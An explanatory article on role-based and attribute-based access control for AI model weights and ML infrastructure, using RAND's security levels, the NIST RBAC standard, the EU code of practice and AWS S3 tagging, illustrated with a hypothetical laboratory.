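# Role-based and attribute-based access control for model weights and ML infrastructure

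## What access to model weights means and who needs it

In computer security, access control determines which people and programs may use a resource and what they may do with it. For a company that develops artificial intelligence, the most sensitive resources include the weights of its models and the machines that store and run them. Two well-known ways to write the rules are role-based access control (RBAC) and attribute-based access control (ABAC). Under RBAC, permissions attach to roles such as "pretraining researcher", and anyone who holds the role has its permissions. Under ABAC, rules allow or deny a request based on facts about the person, the resource, the action and the circumstances, such as the date of the request.

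### Weights, checkpoints and clusters

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture, the fixed structure they fit into, can run the model. Long training runs are prone to hardware failures, so the training program saves the weights at intervals. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is in practice a set of very large files. These files are often kept in a storage bucket, a named container in a cloud storage service with its own access rules. Training runs on a training cluster, a large group of networked machines with AI chips, which load a checkpoint at the start of a job and write new ones back to storage. Someone can therefore get the weights through the bucket or through any machine on the cluster that has a checkpoint in its memory or on its disk.

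*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, explains why weights are the files a thief would most want to steal from an AI developer. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and some computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The stolen copy works as well as the original and never contacts the developer's servers, so the developer cannot switch it off. Cancelling a password or permission affects only the developer's own machines. The model's trained refusals also offer little protection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, notes that anyone who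 holds the weights can easily remove such safeguards with further training. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

A hypothetical laboratory has 60 people. Its pretraining team builds the base model from huge amounts of text, its post-training team turns that model into a usable assistant, its interpretability team studies how the model works internally, and its infrastructure team runs the storage and the cluster. Staff from all four teams also form projects, currently 12, most lasting only weeks or months. The flagship checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes. Maya, a pretraining researcher, joins an interpretability project for six weeks. The laboratory must decide whether she may read the checkpoint, copy it to another bucket, or send it to another site.

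### Reading, copying, moving and deleting

Before any of that, the system has to verify that the request comes from Maya. This step is called authentication, and she completes it with her password and hardware key. Authorization is the separate decision about what Maya may do once her identity is verified. The person, program or AI agent making a request is called the principal. Good authentication can't fix a bad authorization rule. If the rule lets all 60 employees read the flagship checkpoint, all 60 can read it even when the identity check works perfectly.

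A permission is the right to perform one action on one resource. When a user reads a file, the storage service returns its contents. Copying a file means reading it and writing it somewhere else, and moving it means copying it and then deleting the original. Deleting a file leaks nothing and leaves other copies in place, but it can destroy months of work.

A storage service can let Maya read the checkpoint and forbid her to write to any of the laboratory's other buckets, but it cannot control the data after delivery. Once her program receives the checkpoint's bytes, it can write them to any disk or network address it can reach. Sending all 2 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. A rule that grants "read" but withholds "copy" therefore does little more than prevent accidental copying, unless a control outside the storage service blocks those destinations.

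A customer who types questions into a chatbot does not need permission to read the model's weights, and does not have it. A program on the developer's server uses its own read permission to load the weights, compute an answer and send back text. Each answer depends on the weights but reveals very little about them.

Queries can still reveal some information about the weights. Shah and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others in which an attacker uses many queries to recover approximate weights or details of the architecture. They also mention distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. Whether a query amounts to reading the weights depends on what the interface returns. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight, chosen by its position. A short script can call it repeatedly until it has all the weights.

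### Why so many people end up with access

Shah and colleagues explain that many people have access to the weights because collecting data, pretraining and post-training take an immense effort by many teams. In the example laboratory, the pretraining team needs to restart runs from checkpoints, the post-training team starts from those checkpoints and produces modified ones, and the infrastructure team has to repair the storage when it breaks. Outsiders may also have a case for access, for instance independent evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities and want to see its internal signals.

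Google DeepMind starts with least privilege, the rule that each principal gets only the permissions its current work needs. Shah and colleagues add that access should last only as long as the need does. They apply this to buildings and clusters as well as software, and they want a dedicated team to continuously monitor who has access to what and how each person uses it, so that it can find permissions to withdraw. For Maya, this would mean access that ends after six weeks and a check on whether she still needs her old pretraining permissions in the meantime. This check is easy to forget when someone moves to different work.

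People can need a model for their work without needing its raw weights. RAND holds that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights. Shah and colleagues want fewer people to have unilateral access to the weights. They say this requires interfaces through which staff can do their ordinary machine-learning work, so that the security team can harden the interface instead of trusting each user. Without such interfaces, strict limits on access would stop research.

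### RAND's security levels

RAND's report also introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which grade a system by the strongest attacker it can probably withstand. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and set a benchmark for each level that lists the minimum measures a system would need, including those of the levels below. The table shows the attackers for each level and a few of the measures that concern access to weights.

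| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of RAND's measures for access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few predefined roles; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; access for relevant staff, including the whole development team |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No direct read access outside an isolated network; several approvers for every full copy |
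| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The leading laboratories' current security levels are not public. In *Security*, an undated talk that the research group FAR.AI put online, the speaker guessed that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. That guess may well be out of date.

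The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for Maya. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, and at that level she could read the checkpoint as a member of the relevant staff. At SL3, RAND bars even authorized users from reading the weights directly, because direct read access "enables trivial copying", and offers three alternatives. Staff can work through functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For fine-tuning, one such function would run the model forward and return the output of its last layer, and another would pass back the error signals that training needs. Staff can also run any code on a server with an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave. Or they can work freely with the weights on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

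RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows fit none of these. Its example is popular software for debugging and interpretability research that gives the user the full weights, so Maya's project is among the hardest cases. Her colleagues in post-training could probably work with certified functions, but an interpretability researcher often does not know in advance which part of the model she will want to look at.

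How much protection an egress limit gives depends heavily on how much data it lets out and how large the checkpoint is. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's examples, the laboratory's 2-terabyte checkpoint would need about 570 years to leave the server. RAND also suggests that approved researchers might each get a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take the whole checkpoint in 40 months. But a thief may not need all of it, since models still work decently when each weight is reduced to 4 bits. RAND advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one, in which case the theft would take at most four months. The experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, and others called them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

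They also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run arbitrary code behind an egress limit, 50 to have direct access on the isolated network, and 20 to be able to make copies. RAND adds that better interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity.

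These ceilings suit a large company. In a laboratory of 60 people, the limit of 100 excludes nobody and the limit of 50 excludes ten. Nearly all the restriction there comes from another part of the same benchmark, which reserves the more flexible interfaces for people with a concrete need and requires them to renew their permissions periodically. The benchmark does not define what counts as a need, so somebody has to decide.

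### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code published on July 10, 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the most advanced models and uses the word "parameters" for weights.

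Signatories commit to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased parameters. They control access on those devices, with an alert if someone copies parameters to a device the company does not manage. They also encrypt parameters in storage and in transit. They explicitly authorize each person and piece of software with access, and review the authorizations at least every six months. They limit how many people can reach the parameters through an interface that has not been hardened, though the chapter sets no number. They run background checks on staff who have or might get access. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice to the EU's AI Office.

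The commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. If the laboratory's flagship fell behind the best open model, the commitment would no longer apply to it, however valuable the checkpoint still was to its owner. The six-month check is also slow for a project like Maya's. If she got her permission just after one review and nobody withdrew it when she left, it could remain active for more than four months after the project ended. Shah and colleagues propose a much stricter time limit.

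### Six ways of deciding

Neither RAND's levels nor the European code prescribes one mechanism for turning "people who need it" into a yes or no for a particular request. Computer security has several, and each would look at something different about Maya:

- With an owner's list, whoever controls a file names the people who may use it, so the engineer who saved the checkpoint could simply add her.
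- With role-based access control, she has whatever permissions belong to the roles she holds.
- With attribute-based access control, a rule could let her read the checkpoint because her current project is on interpretability, the checkpoint is open to research and the date falls within her six weeks.
- With relationship-based access control (ReBAC), her access follows from a chain of recorded relations: she belongs to the project, and the project may use the checkpoint.
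- With mandatory access control, the system compares a sensitivity label on the checkpoint with her clearance, and even the checkpoint's owner cannot waive the result.
- With multi-party authorization, the action waits until two or more people have approved it, as under Anthropic's two-party control.

Access control usually starts with roles. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protecting AI systems from development to use, recommends role-based controls for weights, and the SL1 benchmark already relies on a small set of roles such as engineering, human resources and IT. With roles that broad, Maya's permissions stay the same when she changes project, because she is in engineering before, during and after the six weeks.

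## Roles in a research lab under the NIST standard

A laboratory can define a role for each team, project or task instead of using roles as broad as "engineering", and it can forbid certain combinations of roles. The usual method follows a 1990s model designed with banks, hospitals and government offices in mind.

### From military security to a common standard

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computers that specified mandatory access controls, based on labels and clearances, and discretionary ones, such as an owner's list of permitted users. Outside the military, discretionary controls became the norm. In *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argued that these were wrong for most organizations, because employees usually do not own the information they work with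 and so should not be able to pass on access as they please. A hospital lets a doctor prescribe medicine, for example, but the doctor cannot give that permission to a nurse. By the same reasoning, an engineer who saves a model checkpoint should not decide who else can read it.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's (1992) model has three rules. A person can act only through a role, the person must be authorized to take on that role, and the role must allow the action. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) then described four models. The base model contains users, roles, permissions and sessions. The second adds role hierarchies to the base model, the third instead adds constraints, and the fourth has both.

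NIST merged the two lines of work in 2000. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) revised the merged model and kept only features that at least one product or reference implementation already had. The American National Standards Institute adopted the model on February 11, 2004, according to NIST. The definitions below follow the 2001 proposal, with shorter names for some of the sets.

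### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

USERS is the set of people, ROLES the set of job functions, and PRMS the set of permissions, such as "read the flagship checkpoint". An administrator maintains two lists that connect them:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, is a set of pairs (u, r). Each pair means that person u holds role r.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES, is a set of pairs (p, r). Each pair means that role r includes permission p.

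A person can hold many roles and a role can have many holders, and the same goes for roles and permissions. No entry connects Maya directly to a checkpoint, so she can read it only if she has a role in UA that has the read permission in PA.

When she logs in, she opens a session and activates some or all of her roles. Her permissions in session s are those of every active role taken together:

perms(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s }

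The system allows Maya's request if any of her active roles includes the permission. Sandhu and colleagues point out that someone with a powerful role can leave it inactive until a task requires it. That limits the damage from a mistake or from a malicious program running in her session. It doesn't restrict Maya herself, because she can activate any of her roles at any time. Activating another role can only add permissions, because the model has no entry that takes one away.

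A role hierarchy saves the administrator from repeating common permissions in every role. It is a partial order on ROLES, written r₁ ≥ r₂ and read as "r₁ is senior to r₂". The senior role has all the permissions of the junior one, and everyone who holds the senior role also counts as a holder of the junior one. Inheritance passes down a chain of roles, and two different roles cannot inherit from each other. With a hierarchy, the people authorized for a role are

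auth(r) = { u : (u, r′) ∈ UA for some role r′ ≥ r }

### A role table for the laboratory

RAND's recommendation of role-based controls does not say which roles a developer should have. The example laboratory could start with seven:

| Role | Inherits from | Permissions of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | none | Read internal documents; list the names of checkpoints |
| Trainer | Staff | Start training jobs on the cluster |
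| Pretraining researcher | Trainer | Read and write checkpoints of the current pretraining run |
| Post-training researcher | Trainer | Read the flagship checkpoint; write modified versions |
| Interpretability researcher | Staff | Read the flagship checkpoint |
| Infrastructure engineer | Staff | Copy, move and delete any checkpoint |
| Release approver | Staff | Mark a checkpoint as approved for release |

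Nobody holds the Trainer role directly. It groups the permissions that the two training teams share, and it will also make it easier to write a rule about both teams.

The permissions in this table are crude. Ferraiolo and Kuhn preferred to control transactions, meaning a program together with the data it touches. In their example, a bank teller and an accounting supervisor need the same read and write access to the same files, but the teller may run only the program that records deposits, and the supervisor only the one that corrects them. A lab could similarly replace the permission "read the checkpoints of the current run" with "restart the run from its latest checkpoint". A program would then load the weights, and the researcher would never receive the file. This is close to the certified functions that RAND wants at SL3, and the role model accommodates it easily. Somebody still has to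 write the program and make sure it cannot leak the weights in some other way.

### Separating training from release

The laboratory may want to prevent anyone who trains models from approving their release, because people who have spent months on a model may be too willing to overlook its faults. For this, the standard provides static separation of duty, which restricts which roles one person may hold.

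Each constraint is a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is a whole number of at least 2. No user may hold n or more roles from rs. In symbols, with |t| for the number of roles in t:

for every t ⊆ rs with |t| ≥ n, the intersection of auth(r) over all r in t is empty

Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a company that has four roles in its purchasing process and lets nobody hold three of them. In this example, rs contains the four roles and n is 3, so one person may hold any two.

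The laboratory can use the constraint ({Trainer, Release approver}, 2) to stop anyone who trains models from approving releases. The formula counts everyone authorized for a role, including people who inherit it, so Trainer covers both pretraining and post-training researchers. Putting Pretraining researcher, Post-training researcher and Release approver in one set would not work as well. With n = 2, the rule would also stop anyone from working in both pretraining and post-training, a harmless combination. With n = 3, it would let a pretraining researcher approve releases.

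To test it, suppose Maya is a pretraining researcher, Jonas is a post-training researcher, and Lena is both an interpretability researcher and a release approver. Tom has no role yet. The table applies each change separately to this starting assignment.

| Change | auth(Trainer) | auth(Release approver) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maya, Jonas | Lena | Allowed |
| Jonas also becomes a release approver | Maya, Jonas | Lena, Jonas | Refused |
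| Tom gets a new "director" role, senior to both | Maya, Jonas, Tom | Lena, Tom | Refused |
| Maya moves to interpretability, then becomes a release approver | Jonas | Lena, Maya | Allowed |

Sandhu and colleagues left open whether a supervisor might break such a rule by inheriting both roles. The 2001 proposal rules this out. The last row is more troubling. UA records only the roles people hold today, so Maya can now approve a model that she helped to train. This seldom matters much in a bank, where a clerk may stay in one department for years, but it could happen unintentionally in a laboratory where people change projects every few weeks.

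The constraint also does not prevent collusion. Jonas can ask Lena to approve his model as a favour, with each of them acting within a single role. Ferraiolo and colleagues accept this. They see separation as a way to ensure that fraud and major errors require several people to collude. They advise giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests, but a 60-person company waiting for one launch may not have many people whose interests diverge.

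Other gaps come from how the laboratory sets up its accounts and permissions. Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation of duties fails if one person has two user accounts, because the system treats that person as two people. They also warn about two permissions that allow the same operation. In the role table, an infrastructure engineer can copy any checkpoint. If that includes copying an unapproved checkpoint into the bucket that serves customers, the engineer can release it without the approver's role.

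AI agents make the problem of duplicate accounts worse. The 1996 and 2001 papers both treat users as human beings for simplicity, but note that the concept could extend to autonomous agents. If the laboratory gives agents their own accounts, Jonas could hold the post-training role while an agent that follows his instructions holds the approver's role, and the formula would show no overlap. The laboratory would need to record who controls each agent and count the agent's roles as that person's.

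### Limits within a session

Static separation can be too rigid for a small organization, which may not have enough people to keep the roles apart. Dynamic separation of duty lets one person hold conflicting roles but not use them together. It uses the same kind of pair (rs, n), and the limit applies to the roles active in a session:

for every session s, fewer than n roles from rs are active in s

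Ferraiolo and colleagues describe a shop employee who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor. A supervisor may approve corrections to a cashier's open drawer. To act as supervisor, the employee must first drop the cashier role, which forces the drawer to close. This prevents employees from approving corrections to their own open drawers.

Training a model has no step equivalent to closing a cash drawer before changing roles. Suppose Jonas holds both the Post-training researcher and Release approver roles, under a dynamic constraint with n = 2, which prevents him from activating both in one session. He can write a new checkpoint in a researcher session, then open an approver session and approve it, without closing the first. The system allows this because each session has only one active role from the set. The proposal's text describes limits "within or across a user's sessions", but its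 formula checks each session separately.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 paper described a stricter form of dynamic separation, in which the same person could initiate some payments and authorize others, but never authorize a payment he or she had initiated. This rule would stop Jonas, and it would also stop Maya after her move, but the system would have to record who trained each checkpoint and compare that name with the approver's. Descriptions of the standard sometimes confuse this rule with the session formula. *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010) illustrates dynamic separation with an employee who may request and approve purchases, but never both for the same purchase. That is the 1992 rule, and a product that enforces only the session formula does not provide it.

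Sandhu and colleagues suggest another compromise. A company could let someone be a programmer on one project and a tester on another, but not both on the same one. In the laboratory, Jonas could then approve models he had no part in. With roles alone, every project that trains a model would need its own trainer role, approver role and constraint. These roles and constraints would still not control the order of events, such as a requirement that safety tests come before approval. Sandhu and colleagues regard sequences of operations as outside the scope of role-based control, and expect other mechanisms on top of it to handle them.

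### Maya's six weeks

Roles are meant to make it easy to move someone between jobs. The administrator adds the pair (Maya, Interpretability researcher) to UA and removes (Maya, Pretraining researcher). Without roles, as Ferraiolo and colleagues note, the administrator would have to revoke each of her old permissions and grant each new one individually.

After the change, Maya can read the flagship checkpoint but can't copy it to another bucket, because her role includes no permission to write there. The table doesn't cover sending the weights to another site, so whether she can do that depends on the network.

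A pair in UA has no end date, so after six weeks Maya is still an interpretability researcher, and she remains one until someone remembers to reverse the change. The administrator may also have left her old role in place, perhaps because the pretraining team still had questions for her. She could then both write to the current run and read the flagship, and after a few more projects she might hold every research role in the laboratory.

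O'Connor and Loomis call this "entitlement creep", and give the example of a trader at the French bank Société Générale who had kept back-office permissions that nobody had removed from his account. He used them to get around the bank's internal controls and make fraudulent trades, which cost the bank billions. A static constraint between back-office and trading roles might have forced someone to notice, since the system would have blocked the trading role until an administrator withdrew the back-office one. The laboratory has no such constraint between its pretraining and interpretability roles, and has little reason to add one.

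The role also gives Maya more access than her project needs. The whole interpretability team shares it, so it has to cover whatever any member works on. If another interpretability project needs a more sensitive checkpoint and the administrator adds it to the role, Maya can read that checkpoint too.

### How 7 roles become 144

The natural remedy is to make the roles narrower. The laboratory has 12 projects. Suppose it also marks each checkpoint with one of three sensitivity labels and distinguishes four sets of rights: read; read and write; read, write and copy; and all of these plus delete. If access depends on project, label and set of rights, the laboratory needs a role for each combination, or 12 × 3 × 4 = 144 roles.

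Nineteen separate roles (12 for projects, 3 for labels and 4 for rights) are not enough, because a session's permissions are the union of what its roles allow. Suppose Maya holds "Project 7", "Restricted" and "Read". To have any effect, the "Restricted" role must contain permissions on restricted checkpoints, and it then gives her those permissions for every project. The core model cannot combine these roles to let her read only checkpoints that are both restricted and part of Project 7. The administrator has to work out that overlap in advance and create a separate role for it. Attribute rules avoid this problem because one rule can require several conditions at once.

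A role hierarchy simplifies assigning permissions but leaves the number of roles at 144. The four sets of rights are nested, so "read and write" can inherit from "read", and the administrator enters each permission only once. Sometimes a hierarchy adds roles. Sandhu and colleagues consider test engineers who want to keep unfinished work from a project supervisor whose role would inherit access to it. They give the engineers a second, private role from which the supervisor's role does not inherit. To do this for a whole subproject with four roles, they replicate all four.

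The figure of 144 is an upper limit. If every project used checkpoints of only one label, 48 roles would be enough. But the projects last only three months on average, so the laboratory would start 48 projects a year. At 12 roles each, it would create 576 roles a year, or more than two every working day, and have to retire about as many.

Sandhu and colleagues wrote that large systems can have hundreds or thousands of roles, and called managing them a formidable task. In a large company, though, one role may cover hundreds of tellers or nurses, so defining it is worth the effort. With 144 roles for 60 people, many roles would have one holder or none, and a role with one holder only adds a step to giving that person the permissions directly.

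An administrator in this position has good reasons to hand out broad roles. Researchers who lack a permission cannot work and complain at once, but they have little reason to report having too many. O'Connor and Loomis estimated that faster assignment of permissions saved companies $29.80 per employee per year in lost working time, but only $2.38 in administrators' time. A single "Researcher" role that can read everything prevents most of the delay and lets new members of the laboratory start work on their first day, but it also lets all of them read the flagship checkpoint.

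Broad roles also tend to accumulate permissions. An administrator who adds a permission for one project gives it to every holder of the role, and may never remove it. Role mining, in which an algorithm groups the permissions people already have into roles, can help find better roles. But O'Connor and Loomis warn that if those permissions are wrong, the company ends up with the same wrong policy in the form of roles. OpenAI has taken a different approach, with a tool that suggests suitable roles to employees who ask for access.

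### The case for roles

People who favour role-based control would blame the laboratory for its 144 roles, because a role is supposed to be a job function and a six-week project is not one. Sandhu and colleagues argue that roles are useful because an organization's functions change less often than the people who perform them. They cite a NIST study of 28 organizations, in which a role's permissions changed slowly compared with its membership. Once a hospital has decided what a pharmacist may do, for example, it can hire and lose pharmacists for years without revisiting that decision. Ferraiolo and Kuhn called a role-based policy "the only logical choice" for organizations with high staff turnover.

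The second argument for roles is that they make access easier to audit. The seven-row table is short enough for the laboratory's managers to read and correct, even if they know nothing about storage systems. One company told O'Connor and Loomis that it had adopted roles because the managers who authorize access understood business roles but not the names of mainframe transactions. Nobody can easily tell whether thousands of individual permissions, taken together, still match what the company wants.

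Some products are easier to audit than others. To find out who can read the flagship checkpoint, an auditor needs to know which roles include that permission and who holds those roles. Sandhu and colleagues thought both should be about equally easy to look up. The 2001 proposal requires a product to list a role's holders and a person's roles, but makes listing a role's permissions optional because many well-accepted products could not do it. A laboratory could therefore buy a system that meets the core of the proposal and still have to search its storage settings to find out who can read its weights.

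Roles also let a company delegate access management. Under the scheme of Sandhu and colleagues, a chief security officer sets constraints, and local administrators decide who joins which role within those constraints. A project lead could add Maya to the project without waiting for the central team, but the constraints would prevent the lead from making her both trainer and approver. The scheme can also bar administrators from holding ordinary roles, so that they manage access to the weights without having it themselves. This is valuable to a developer worried about insiders, although an administrator could still give a role to an accomplice.

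The wording of the original model gives the defenders a reasonable answer on projects. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's third rule requires that a person's role allow an action, but it doesn't make the role sufficient. Their example is a trainee who holds the supervisor role but may use only part of it. The laboratory could likewise keep its seven roles as an outer limit and use a second check to decide whether Maya's current project covers this checkpoint. That check might be an attribute rule or a record of project membership like those in Google's authorization system Zanzibar.

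This seems the best use of roles in a fast-changing laboratory, but it gives up part of the original claim. Ferraiolo and Kuhn had in mind people moving through fixed jobs, while the laboratory mostly has the same 60 people moving through temporary projects. Roles suit its infrastructure engineers and release approvers well because their functions are stable. Maya's role shows whether she is the kind of employee who might read the flagship checkpoint, but not whether she needs it this month, which is harder to determine.

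### What companies gained from roles

NIST twice paid the research institute RTI to estimate the economic effects of role-based access control. *The Economic Impact of Role-Based Access Control* (Gallaher, O'Connor and Kropp, 2002), written before most companies had adopted such control, forecast net benefits of $671 million through 2006, in 2000 dollars, and attributed $295 million of that to NIST's work. The forecast drew on interviews, an internet survey and a case study of one insurance company.

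For a retrospective study in 2010, O'Connor and Loomis surveyed managers of access systems between July and September, and more than 150 companies gave them enough information for the analysis. The participating companies, including those that only gave interviews, employed 2 million people, or 4.5% of the workforce of organizations with more than 500 employees in the industries studied. O'Connor and Loomis compared the hours spent on various tasks with and without roles, multiplied them by average wages, and extrapolated the results to all organizations of that size in those industries.

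Role-based access control saved an estimated $11 billion between 1994 and 2009, before subtracting $5 billion in adoption costs. Introducing roles took about 18 months on average and cost $241 per employee, mostly in staff time spent designing policies and matching people and permissions to roles. In 2009 the yearly benefit was about $143 per employee, so a typical company would recover the cost after about 20 months of full use. More than three quarters of the benefit came from easier maintenance and review of the access policy, and 84% of respondents said that roles made this work more efficient. These results support the argument about audits, at least for large companies with stable jobs.

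The $1.1 billion estimate of NIST's own contribution is less certain because it rests largely on a finding from the 2002 interviews that NIST's work brought role-based products to market a year earlier. NIST also reports that most users in enterprises of 500 or more were using role-based control by 2010, based on a projection of 50.5% for the end of that year. That figure counted anyone with at least some permissions managed through roles.

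Neither study shows whether roles prevent theft. Both left security benefits out of their totals because companies would not share the information or the effects varied too much. The 2010 estimates also exclude organizations as small as the example laboratory, but they suggest that roles suit some systems better than others. Roles were the main form of access control for 56% of respondents' human-resources systems, but for only 27% of their directory services and 20% of their web services, where lists of named users were more common.

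O'Connor and Loomis concluded that roles will always cost too much to define and maintain for some users and permissions. In the early 2000s, some companies tried to manage access to all their systems through roles, and several of those projects failed. Consultants later advised starting with the most important systems, and most companies ended up using both roles and other methods. By the early 2010s, NIST was revising the standard to combine roles with attributes.

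## Sensitivity labels on checkpoints in cloud storage

A 2011 federal roadmap recommended attribute-based access control (ABAC) to US agencies that wanted to share information with one another, but the government had no common definition of it. In January 2014, NIST published *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014). The guide defines an attribute as a name with a value, such as "clearance: restricted". It treats an owner's list of permitted users as roughly a special case of ABAC that tests only identity, and role-based control as one that tests only the role.

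A checkpoint's most important attributes here are its sensitivity label and its project. In cloud storage, both can be stored as tags, which are short name-value pairs attached to a file or a bucket.

### One request from start to finish

The example laboratory adopts this policy: people may read a checkpoint if their clearance is at least its label, they belong to its project, and their device is managed, meaning that the laboratory's IT staff administer it. The labels are 1 (internal), 2 (restricted) and 3 (critical), and clearances use the same scale. For a person p, a checkpoint c and a device d, the rule is:

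allow read(p, c, d) if clearance(p) ≥ label(c) and project(c) ∈ projects(p) and managed(d) = yes

Hu and colleagues divide the work among four components. When Maya wants to read the flagship checkpoint, they operate in this order:

1. Before any request, a security engineer writes, tests and stores the rule at the policy administration point.
2. Maya's program requests the checkpoint. The policy enforcement point, which stands in front of the storage, holds the request and forwards it for a decision.
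3. The policy decision point looks up the rule and the attributes it needs.
4. The policy information point fetches their values: Maya's clearance from the security team's records, her projects from a project register, the label and project from the checkpoint's tags, and the status of her laptop from the device-management system.
5. The decision point evaluates the rule, and the enforcement point either releases the data or refuses.

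One decision point can serve the storage, the cluster and the internal websites, so the engineer can correct a rule in one place. But the laboratory has to trust more people than it would with an owner's list, which depends mainly on the owner. The decision about Maya depends on everyone who wrote the rule or supplied one of the values.

### Maya before, during and after the project

Suppose the flagship is restricted and belongs to Project 7, the interpretability project, and Maya has restricted clearance. In the project register, her membership ends six weeks after it starts.

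| Maya's request | Clearance high enough | In Project 7 | Managed device | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week before she joins | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
| Week 3, from her work laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Week 3, from her own laptop | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
| Week 7 | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
| Week 7, if nobody entered an end date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |

The project lead enters an end date when adding Maya, so her access stops without further work, unlike access granted through a role. But access still lingers if a field in the register is left empty, as the last row shows.

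This rule covers only reading. The laboratory would need similar rules for writing, copying and deleting, and an attribute that records which of these rights each member has in a project. About four rules would then replace the 144 roles. A new project would add one value to the register instead of 12 roles. Somebody would still have to record who is on which project, but a laboratory probably already keeps such a list.

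### Tags in Amazon S3

S3 is the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). A sample policy in AWS's *Tagging and access control policies* lets one role read files in an S3 bucket only if they have the tag "environment: production". The laboratory could use "label: restricted" instead. The sample tests whether a tag equals a given value, so a rule that clearance must be at least as high as the label has to be written as a list of the labels each clearance covers. For example, people with restricted clearance may read files tagged "internal" or "restricted".

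User attributes can come from the laboratory's existing directory. One AWS blog post describes combining Microsoft's Active Directory with tags on roles and S3 files. The tags do not describe the reader's device, but the laboratory could issue storage credentials only to managed laptops. It would then check the device at login instead of at every read, so anyone who copied valid credentials to another machine might get around the check.

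In S3, permission to overwrite or delete a file cannot depend on the file's existing tags. If Jonas from post-training has permission to delete files in a bucket, tagging one of them "critical" does not stop him from deleting it.

Tags on a whole bucket can control who writes to it. AWS's *Introducing attribute-based access control for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* gives a policy that lets developers read, write and list files in any bucket tagged "environment: development". But all files in a bucket share its tags, so the laboratory might need a separate bucket for each combination of project and label, up to 36 in all.

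An administrator has to turn on tag-based access control for each bucket, and AWS advises reviewing the existing tags first. Companies also use tags to assign storage costs to departments, so once tags control access, an employee who edits one to correct a cost entry may also change who can read the weights.

Datasets need labels too. AWS's *Using tags with S3 table buckets* describes tags for buckets that store tables, which could serve as a simple data catalogue for training data and test results. An administrator can restrict which tag names people may add or remove. Tagging a table bucket while creating it requires permission for both actions. These tags work much like those on ordinary buckets, but the laboratory would have to keep the labels in the two systems consistent.

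*Introduction to AWS Attribute-Based Access Control*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, points out that tag-based policies generally use wildcards where other policies name people and resources. Only the conditions then limit access. If an engineer deletes a condition by mistake, the policy may cover every bucket in the account.

### Who may change a label

Anyone who can change a checkpoint's label from "critical" to "internal" can let people with the lowest clearance read it. Hu and colleagues therefore say that people must not be able to change a resource's attributes to influence decisions about their own access, and that only security staff should set clearances.

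In S3, changing tags requires its own permission, which an administrator can limit to certain tag names or values, so that researchers can set an "Owner" tag but not the label. AWS has a sample policy that allows the tag names "Owner" and "CreationDate". Its condition requires only one tag name in a request to match, although AWS describes the policy as ensuring that every name is authorized. If a laboratory copied this policy, a researcher could change a label by sending "label: internal" together with an "Owner" tag.

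Hu and colleagues describe a way to detect tampering. A program computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each attribute and signs the whole collection. If someone later changes a label, the signature no longer matches, but the method can't detect a label that was wrong from the start.

The project register needs the same protection as the labels. A project lead who can add members to it can give them access to weights, even if the lead thinks of the register as a planning tool. The clearance condition limits the damage, since new members still cannot access the weights if their clearance is too low.

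### Missing and outdated attributes

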